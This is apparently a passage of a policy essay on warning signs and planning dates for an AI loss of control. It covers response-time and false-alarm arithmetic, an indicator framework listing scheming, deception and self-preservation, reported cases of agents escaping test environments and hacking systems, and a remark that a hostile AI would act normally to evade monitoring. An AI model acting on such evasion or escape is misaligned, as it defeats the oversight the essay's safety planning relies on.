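Signs of capability come earlier, because a new ability usually appears in a laboratory before organizations depend on it. In a sudden takeover, people's means of response might also look intact until they all failed together. Capability is therefore a good guide to when to start checking those means more often, but the results of those checks better indicate how much time is left.

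In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*). This is more worrying than another high test score, because people who can't see what a system is doing may not realize they need to respond.

### An eighteen-month warning for a two-year task

A warning sign is useful only if its lead time is longer than the response time. Lead time is the interval between the sign and the point of no return. Response time is how long people need to notice the sign, agree on what to do and do it.

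Suppose a government needs 3 months to confirm a sign, 9 months to agree on a response with other governments, and 12 months to carry it out:

3 + 9 + 12 = 24 months.

If a government needs 24 months to respond and the warning sign comes 18 months before the point of no return, the government will finish six months too late, even if it responds perfectly at every stage. To succeed, it would need a sign that appears at least six months earlier or a response that takes six months less.

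Slow statistics make this worse. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* lists lagging indicators and too little reaction time among the ways people lose control. If a statistics office publishes annual figures six months after the year ends, a change in January becomes public 18 months later. In the example, the government would learn of the sign on the day the point of no return arrived.

Confirming a sign may also take longer for AI than for weapons. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missiles but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons each gave off. Experts have no comparable measurement for AI that everyone would accept, so governments could spend months arguing about whether a sign was real.

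Carrying out a decision can be quick if it affects only a few products. When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, they went offline the same day. Replacing the AI systems in a country's hospitals would take much longer, and, as in Tarvia, the job may grow while people delay.

An average lead time can also mislead. Suppose a sign comes 24 months before the point on average, but its actual lead time is equally likely to be anything from 12 to 36 months. A government with a response time of 24 months will be too late half the time. If it cuts its response time to 18 months, it will be in time in

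(36 − 18) / (36 − 12) = 75%

of cases.

In *AI 2027*, the safety team finds evidence against Agent-4 in September, and people lose control at the end of December. A response that takes 24 months would come too late. Only people who already have the authority to stop the system and can decide within weeks could act on that evidence in time.

### How often the alarm would be wrong

Looking for earlier signs usually means accepting weaker ones, which produce more false alarms. Stix and colleagues worry that unclear definitions of loss of control could encourage false alarms and make real warnings harder to identify. But even with a clear definition, most alarms will be false if the danger is rare.

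Suppose that in any given year there is a 2% chance that the point of no return is close enough to require immediate action. An alarm goes off in 80% of the years when it is that close, and in 10% of the years when it isn't. Out of 1,000 such years, 20 are dangerous and the alarm detects 16 of them. The other 980 years produce 98 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

16 / (16 + 98) = 14%.

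Responding to an alarm can be worthwhile even though about six out of seven are false. If a response would halve the chance of disaster, it would lower that chance from about 14% to 7%, which is worthwhile if the disaster would be more than about 14 times as bad as the cost of responding. At those odds, the risk of permanently losing human influence would easily justify a three-month inspection, though perhaps not the immediate closure of every data center. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) argue in *AI Loss of Control Risk* that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority.

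A second alarm helps if it is independent of the first. Suppose it has the same error rates and people act only when both go off. They then detect 64% of the dangerous years, missing more than a third, but have false alarms in only 1% of the safe ones. In 1,000 years that makes 12.8 real alarms and 9.8 false ones, so the chance that a double alarm is real rises to 57%. The improvement would be smaller if both alarms reacted to the same thing, such as a burst of media interest in AI.

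Reacting to any one of many alarms has the opposite effect. With 12 independent indicators, each with a 10% false-alarm rate, at least one would go off in

1 − 0.9¹² = 72%

of safe years. Officials who received an urgent warning nearly three years out of four would soon stop reading them.

### Indicators of misbehaving AI

Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for attacks, which separates indicators (behavior that might signal a threat) from indications (documented cases of that behavior). Their seven indicators are:

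- scheming
- deception
- manipulation of people
- self-preserving behavior
- acquiring resources without authorization
- goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation
- drift, in which a system gradually becomes less aligned during use

A scale of warning levels from 0 to 5 combines these indicators. At Level 1, the behavior has appeared only in research. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in products people use, and Level 3 requires either consistent patterns across several products or uses, or two indicators in the same system. By Level 5, corrective measures no longer work and the harm is widespread. The scale also has a line beyond which people can't return systems to a safe state without destructive measures.

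Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, but they report that all seven indicators have appeared in experiments and in deployed products. By their definitions, this suggests at least Level 2.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026) presents the framework as a way to communicate warnings before the point of no return. However, the levels rank how serious the evidence is, not how much time remains. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by Level 4, AI systems may already be in large-scale use and may act too fast for people to contain them. A government that planned to respond at Level 4 might therefore have no time to do so.

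The framework came out of four closed-door discussions, expert interviews and two crisis simulations. Nobody has tested whether its levels predict a loss of control. There is more research on the individual behaviors, but it has serious gaps. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* examined 19 studies of eight properties, many of which resemble the seven indicators. None of the studies was rated highly for how well its results would carry over to real use.

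The broadest evidence concerned strategic deception, but the paper judged even that case only "weakly plausible". For autonomous replication, two studies had conflicting results. These ratings describe the quality of the evidence, not probability. They cover systems available up to mid-2025, which are now well behind the best models. The paper adds that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically, because that would be irresponsible. People may therefore have to act on some indicators without knowing their error rates.

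*Signals in the Noise*, published in June 2026, proposes monitoring for uncontrolled AI systems from outside the AI companies. Drawing on 14 expert interviews, it lists 12 traces that such a system might leave in public or partly public sources, including conversations that users post online, unexpected network connections and incident databases. It rates each trace for how easy it is to monitor and how much it would reveal. Independent groups could start monitoring the easiest ones without special legal powers or help from AI companies.

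According to *Signals in the Noise*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, analyzed more than 183,000 publicly shared conversations and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents was 4.9 times as high at the end of that period as at the start. That increase is hard to interpret because more people may have been using AI agents or posting their conversations. If the number of conversations in which an incident could have been observed had tripled, the rate of incidents would be only 1.6 times as high.

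The larger framework remains untested because no loss of control, as the paper defines it, has been confirmed. According to the paper, public sources alone also can't reveal one in real time or with high confidence. Public monitoring is therefore better for identifying trends than for raising an urgent alarm.

### Indicators of human influence

For gradual disempowerment, Moon and Boudreaux measure who has the power to settle a decision. A coalition is decisive if its members can get their way whenever they agree, and minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Their three metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them.

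For example, in a committee of five that decides by majority vote, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. Suppose AI systems replace some of the members.

| AI members | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

With two AI members, people can still decide by themselves, but only if all three agree. The third replacement takes away that ability and lets the AI members decide alone. An observer who counted only the people on the committee would see each replacement as an equal step.

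In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything, and Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how close society is to that state. A human dictator would also fit this description, so it matters who belongs to the coalition. The table also does not capture what they call agenda control, in which AI decides what options people see. Five people choosing from a shortlist that an AI system wrote would still appear in the top row.

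This is a mathematical model, and no measure of lost human agency is widely accepted yet. In June, RAND reported that the team was still developing "agency audits" that governments and companies could use when a new AI model comes out.

Simpler measures can be ambiguous. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed measures don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If officials overrode 8% of an AI system's recommendations in 2027 and 2% in 2029, they might have stopped paying attention, or the system might have improved. The post suggests sending overseers examples they should reject and checking whether they do. If the officials caught 80 of 100 planted errors in 2027 but only 30 in 2029, a better AI system wouldn't explain the decline. A commenter pointed out that such tests mostly cover expected mistakes. They can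 also miss institutional failures, such as an official who notices an error but fears liability for acting on it.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) measured potential disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They used an automated tool to look for signs that users might form false beliefs, hand over moral judgments or act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

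In a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and a change in who gave feedback could explain the increase. Users also rated these cases more favorably than average, so customer satisfaction would be a poor warning sign. The study measured a risk to individuals. People could follow an AI system's dating advice word for word and still vote out a government, while others who never used a chatbot could lose their influence over the state.

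More abstract measures are meant to separate what people cause from what happens to them. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses "empowerment", which is how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next. Someone with four buttons that each open a different door has two bits of empowerment. If an assistant opens the doors on its own schedule whatever the person presses, the person may still get through every door but has no empowerment. A measure based only on which rooms the person could reach would miss this loss.

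*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares what people attain while taking an AI system's advice with what they could have attained without it. It judges both outcomes by the goals people had at the start, so those who learned to want less wouldn't automatically appear better off. This is a good way to handle changing preferences, but applying it to a whole society would require estimating how that society would have developed without AI.

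### Slower recovery as a warning

Ecologists and climate scientists look for warnings in how a system fluctuates. As a system approaches a threshold, the forces that return it to its usual state weaken, so it recovers more slowly from small shocks. The effects of successive shocks then overlap, which increases both variance (how widely measurements spread around their average) and autocorrelation (how closely each measurement resembles the one before it).

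The model of AI dependence in the previous section behaves this way. The table is based on small random shocks of constant strength, and one unit of time again equals two years.

| Pressure to adopt AI | Time for a shock to fade by 63% | Variance, compared with no pressure | Autocorrelation from year to year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 year | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 years | 2.3 times | 0.65 |
| 0.38 | 10.5 years | 10.5 times | 0.91 |

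The threshold is at about 0.385, so the signs are strongest just before it. An observer can see them without knowing exactly where the threshold is.

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues tested the idea on a whole lake in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011). Over three years they gradually added predatory fish to destabilize the food web, and they monitored a neighboring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the food web had finished changing, which shows that the method can work outside a computer. However, the point of no return may have come before the change was complete, which would have left less time to act. The researchers also knew what was putting pressure on the lake and could compare it with another one, but there is no human civilization without AI to use for comparison.

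The signs may not appear if conditions change too quickly. In the earlier example, the pressure jumped from 0.3 to 0.5, skipping the range where the signs are strongest, so the figures would have stayed at the values in the table's middle row until the threshold was crossed. People then had 6.4 years left, enough time for only six annual measurements.

Noise is another difficulty. Even with 20 years of annual measurements at each level, it would be hard to distinguish an autocorrelation of 0.37 from one of 0.65, because the expected error in the difference is about as large as the difference itself. A large shock could also tip a society into disempowerment while it was still some way from the threshold.

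Using these statistics also assumes that the system isn't trying to look stable. That is true of a lake, but an AI system preparing a treacherous turn would have a reason to behave normally, and a government could hide bad figures. The method is therefore more promising for detecting slow changes in institutions, such as in how long hospitals take to recover from computer failures, than for detecting a hostile AI system.

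### Smoke without an alarm

Even a good warning might not get people to act together. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no event would serve as an agreed signal to start working on the danger.

Yudkowsky drew on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, and students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. He attributes this to people looking to see whether others are worried while trying to appear calm themselves.

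A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without looking foolish. Yudkowsky notes that an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door, so he thinks people hesitate over smoke mainly because they fear embarrassment. He expected that without an equivalent for AI, most people would wait too long. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his prediction that in the average case they will "not act at all until after it's essentially over".

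The events of 2026 are a partial test of how quickly Europe responds. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked the companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. On December 4, according to Reuters, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. The roughly seven weeks between these reports are only part of Europe's response time, since an investigation comes before any decision about what to do. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research and so doesn't cover such tests.

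Calls to slow down became much more prominent that year. After the employees' letter in July, Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed him. It isn't clear how far the agents' escapes influenced any of them. But fear of looking foolish can't be the main obstacle when the heads of leading AI companies publicly call for a slowdown, so Yudkowsky's explanation fits 2026 less well than it fitted 2017.

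His prediction that there would be no agreed signal has held up better. Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in early December, while David Sacks had dismissed Amodei's plan. People may react so differently to the same events because they start with different estimates of the danger. In the false-alarm calculation, the same alarm should raise a 2% estimate to 14% and a 20% estimate to 67%. Two people who both reason correctly may therefore still disagree about whether to shut anything down.

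A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people also obey fire alarms because they have practiced since childhood. On this view, the signal can be somewhat arbitrary as long as people already know how to respond. Yudkowsky makes a related point with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which astronomers see an alien spacecraft that will land in 30 years. Anyone who wants to postpone preparations should be able to produce a schedule of what to do and when to start, and is probably procrastinating if they can't.

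Governments could prepare such a schedule for AI without agreeing on how likely a takeover is. For example, they could decide now that if overseers in a critical service fail a planted-error test twice, the service must return some decisions to people until the overseers pass. In the 24-month example, agreeing on the response in advance might cut the nine months of negotiation to two. The total would then fall to 17 months, and the government would finish one month early instead of six months late.

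## Turning the point into a date for planning

AI forecasters publish dates for when AI will reach some level of ability, but planners need a date for the point of no return, which depends on what people can still do about AI. A country that can shut down its data centers within a day might keep its influence for years after AI outperforms human experts. Another country might lose its influence earlier, to weaker systems that it can't do without.

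*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) separates several dates that people lump together as "timelines", including when AI gains a particular ability, when it takes over AI research, when human decisions stop mattering, when AI is visibly in charge, and when everyone is dead.

Economic growth is no better a guide to the date, as Kokotajlo argued in December 2020 in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. A popular milestone then was the world economy doubling in four years, and he warned that people might lose their influence years before that. In *AI 2027*, people lose control before robots transform the economy. Rapid growth can also come first. In *AI 2040*, by the same group, output grows by about 85% a year in the early 2030s with people still in charge.

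### From a milestone to a starting date

A planner can still use a capability forecast after two subtractions:

latest start date = milestone − gap − response time.

The gap is the time from when people lose their influence to when the milestone arrives. If the milestone comes in 2033 and the gap is two years, people lose their influence in 2031, so a response that takes two years has to start by 2029.

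Nobody knows the first two numbers that precisely, so it is better to use ranges. Suppose that the milestone is equally likely to come at any time from the start of 2029 to the start of 2037, and that the gap is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4 years. The point of no return then falls between 2025 and 2037. For the first four years of that period, the chance that it comes within d years of January 2025 is

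d²/64.

A two-year response that starts in January 2027 finishes in January 2029, when d is 4, so it has a 16/64, or 25%, chance of finishing too late. A quarter of the possible start dates are therefore in the past, although the milestone can't arrive for another two years. There is also a 6% chance that the point of no return has passed.

The median start date is January 2029, but a government that wanted a 90% chance of finishing in time should have started in mid-2025.

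This calculation assumes that the gap is unrelated to the date of the milestone. If people lose influence mainly by coming to depend on AI, a later milestone gives them longer to become dependent, so the gap should be longer too. Suppose it rises steadily from 0 years for a 2029 milestone to 4 years for a 2037 one. The start dates then run from 2027 to 2031, so none is in the past. If the gap instead shrinks from 4 years to 0, a third of the start dates are in the past. The ranges for the milestone and the gap are the same in all three cases, so a forecaster should also state how the gap varies with the milestone date.

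The point of no return can come before or after the milestone used to estimate its date. In *AI 2027*, a superhuman AI researcher exists by September 2027, and people lose control about four months later. A planner who starts from that milestone has to add about four months, but one who starts from the first fully self-sufficient AI population has to subtract up to two years.

### Why a late start can still be worthwhile

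The table gives the chance of finishing before the point of no return, using the original ranges. A 25% chance of being too late is therefore shown as 75%.

| Start of the response | If it takes two years | If it takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 75% | 90% |
| January 2028 | 63% | 81% |
| January 2029 | 50% | 69% |
| January 2031 | 25% | 44% |

If a government's response takes two years to complete, each of the first two years it waits lowers its chance of finishing before the point of no return by about 12 percentage points. The possibility that it has already missed the deadline doesn't reduce that loss.

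Even if the latest start date for one plan has certainly passed, people may still have time for a shorter one. It might be too late to negotiate a treaty that takes two years, but not to pass a domestic law that takes six months. People may also keep some influence after the point of no return.

### The forecasts as of November 2026

The AI Futures Project's closely watched forecasts have moved a lot in a year. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April, Kokotajlo (2026) had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, as coding agents improved faster than they expected.

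In August, the group clarified that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it (AI Futures Project). That assumption suits the subtraction above, because a planner first needs to know what happens if nobody acts. Given the same assumption, a successful slowdown wouldn't show the forecasts were wrong.

The newest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 10. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues infer that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of reaching that speedup by November below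 4%. They now think the acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

They use three milestones:

- An **Automated Coder** exists when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The group's April medians for this now look too late.
- A **Superhuman AI Researcher** exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now expect this in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it only a 50% chance before 2029.
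- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

None of these definitions includes what people can still prevent. The time between milestones is also uncertain. In an earlier comparison, changing only the parameter for how quickly AI gets better at choosing research directions lengthened Kokotajlo's estimate of the time between an Automated Coder and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years (AI Futures Project).

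Lifland and colleagues extrapolated the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways, with results ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. If the point of no return follows four months later, as in *AI 2027*, it comes between June 2027 and October 2028. A government that needs 24 months to respond should have started between June 2025 and October 2026, so it is late on all of these estimates. A government that needs six months would need to start between December 2026 and April 2028.

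The four months come from a story, so this result is only as reliable as that assumption. The forecasts are also contested. Mowshowitz thinks the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat under 50%, and that it is possible but unlikely that humanity passes the point of no return that year. He reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause.

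Lifland and colleagues published quickly because of the urgency, and they warn that their modeling may contain errors. They also haven't settled why their previous model was wrong. Planners therefore have good reason to use the whole range of results instead of replacing one precise date with another. But they can't wait for the forecasters to agree, because the disagreement could easily outlast the time available.

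### Buying ten years

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which AI Futures Project released on July 9, is an attempt to change the date. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this a recommendation, not a prediction, and gives it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it "a wish list".

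Kokotajlo explained the plan in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published. It has four principles: buy time, make AI research transparent, spread AI widely, and keep progress reversible. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would check that it did. About 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centers that governments could declare to one another, and the checking equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data center.

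Reversibility matters because a pause can make a later race more dangerous. Companies would keep building data centers during the pause, so if the deal collapsed they might have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as when the pause began. Suppose a race to superintelligence would take 12 months with the original computing power and 4 months with ten times as much. A government that needed six months to respond could stop the first race but not the second. If the deal breaks down, the plan calls for destroying the data centers built since it began, which would return everyone roughly to where they started.

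That would probably become harder every year. In the scenario, AI development pauses in the mid-2030s at the level of top experts, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. Everyone receives a dividend from AI-driven growth. A president who ordered the new data centers destroyed would also destroy much of the public's income, which is close to what Alfour means by a soft point of no return. The promise is most credible in the first few years, when people depend least on the new data centers.

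In the scenario, people hand over control to AI systems in 2040. The chapter for 2038 describes alignment becoming a science, the one for 2039 describes people beginning to trust AI systems, and the one for 2040 describes people "passing the torch". Because people choose the handover, it isn't an AI takeover as defined here, but it could still be disempowerment if they couldn't take control back. It would then be a point of no return with a planned date. Kokotajlo says the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, so the date is at least meant to be flexible.

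A consultant the group paid to criticize the scenario objected to this speed because most people couldn't understand and consent to such a change in two years, even if experts were confident. The consultant also advised removing every date after the deal, since nobody can predict how fast alignment research will go or what citizens will vote for. With 2040 in the title, many people will hear only that the group wants to give AI power by then. The scenario also mixes what the group wants with what it considers feasible, so readers can't tell whether the group would have preferred a slower handover.

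The consultant also objects to the reasons for the plan, partly because it treats a race between the United States and China as the default, which could help cause one. Political disruption at home might make both governments cautious anyway, and an agreement that grew out of domestic laws would be more likely to last. Kokotajlo has moved in this direction, telling Rodriguez and Cox that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese progress mostly builds on American progress, so this would slow both.

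The consultant also doubts that AI will jump to world domination, because its effects on the world have so far lagged far behind its test scores. One of the scenario's authors replied that speeding up AI research inside companies is itself an effect on the world, and probably the most important kind. METR's later estimate strengthens that reply but doesn't settle the dispute, because a company could automate its research long before its AI systems had political power.

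A reader raised a different problem, that limits on data centers won't help if somebody publishes a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader wanted governments to restrict the sharing of research, nearly the opposite of the plan's transparency. Defenders answered that the plan does try to slow the discovery of better methods, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. They added that if only the two governments knew such a method, each could run it without the other finding out, so the deal might not last. This is a strong argument against relying on secrecy, but it doesn't solve the reader's problem if an efficient method exists and someone finds it.

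Some of the plan's sympathizers would restrict the supply of computing power directly, and one of them thought this might gain 15 to 30 years. The plan describes a longer pause as a serious option that might even be better.

The interview discusses a president deciding on the deal in 2028 or 2029, but in the November forecasts Lifland and colleagues think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably exist before then. They want an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterwards. They warn that China could probably steal the method for training such a system, and perhaps the system itself. If that happened, a halt in one country would no longer be enough. If they are right, the early part of the plan has to start much sooner than the interview suggests.

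### What naming a date does to people

People can't avoid relying on some date, even if they never state it. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives the example of law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career. Someone who enrolls is betting that AI won't make the degree worthless soon. Stating the date lets others check that bet. Stating a date also attracts attention. Axios reported that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*.

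The title of *AI 2027* also shows how a date gets distorted. Its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median estimates were later. When they published a forecast with longer timelines that winter, the Irish Examiner ran the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The article gave 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence. Ten months later, the group was warning about 2027 again. A reader who followed only the headlines might reasonably stop listening, although good forecasters should revise their forecasts when the evidence changes.

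The next test comes at the start of 2028. The forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would not exist by then, but if it doesn't, many people will remember the forecast as a failed prediction. Forecasters can limit the damage by publishing the odds with the date and grading themselves afterwards. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%.

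A date can also make people give up, especially if they hear that it has passed. The calculation above is the best reason not to, since work that probably starts too late can still have good odds of success. The opposite mistake is to use an approaching date to justify almost anything.

Suppose an emergency law would let one agency seize any data center without going to court, with a 10% chance that the agency uses this power to make itself permanently unaccountable. If the point of no return is a year away, the law raises the chance of avoiding an AI takeover from 40% to 70%. The chance of avoiding both disasters with the law is then

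0.9 × 70% = 63%,

which is much better than 40%. If the point is 15 years away, the law raises the chance of avoiding a takeover only from 80% to 82%. The chance of avoiding both disasters is then 74%, which is worse than doing nothing. The law is worth passing only if the chance that the point is a year away is above about 21%. A version with quick court review might be nearly as effective and much less dangerous, in which case legislators wouldn't need to agree on the date.

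Mowshowitz recommends planning for both possibilities, so that a plan works if something decisive happens in 2027 and still works if nothing does. A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked what harm Plan A would do if progress turned out slower than its authors expect, and guessed they would say that mishandling a slow future is less serious than mishandling a fast one. That is plausible when the harm is delayed products, but less convincing when it is delayed medical treatments or powers that governments won't give back. A slowdown should therefore have a way to end.

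### Moving the point later

The subtraction treats the response time as fixed, but people can shorten it. In the table, a six-month response that starts in January 2028 has an 81% chance of finishing in time, compared with 75% for a two-year response that starts a year earlier. A government that could cut its response to six months by spending 2027 on preparation would therefore do better than one that began the two-year response in January 2027.

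In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo asks engineers to prepare by developing devices that verify what a data center is doing and kits that let existing chips be used for running finished models but not for training. Governments could prepare by tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and hiring people who understand AI. They could also limit how companies divide their computing power, for example by requiring that 80% go to serving customers, which would leave 20% for research. On November 18, AI Futures Project published a proposal for pacing AI by reallocating computing power.

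Limits like these would let a government slow AI research without taking away the products people use. A government is more likely to use a power if doing so doesn't shut down hospitals. A waiting period between models, like the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposed, could also extend the time between a superhuman AI researcher and the point of no return, for example from four months to six or seven.

A government should test its ability to halt AI development before relying on it. It could order every large developer to stop training for 48 hours, have inspectors check that the chips are idle, and record how long each step takes. Suppose the lawyers need three weeks to draft the order, two companies dispute it for a month, and the inspectors can't get into one site. The government would learn, while it still had time to fix these problems, that a response it expected to take one day takes nearly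 two months.

Such a test could move the point of no return as well as the latest start date. A forecaster might give officials who have never halted a training run a 30% chance of managing it in an emergency, and officials who have done it three times an 80% chance. A group that places the point of no return where this chance falls below 50% would therefore place it later if officials had practiced. Developers will move to new sites and officials will change jobs, so the government would have to repeat the test to maintain its ability to halt a run, probably every few months at the present pace of AI.
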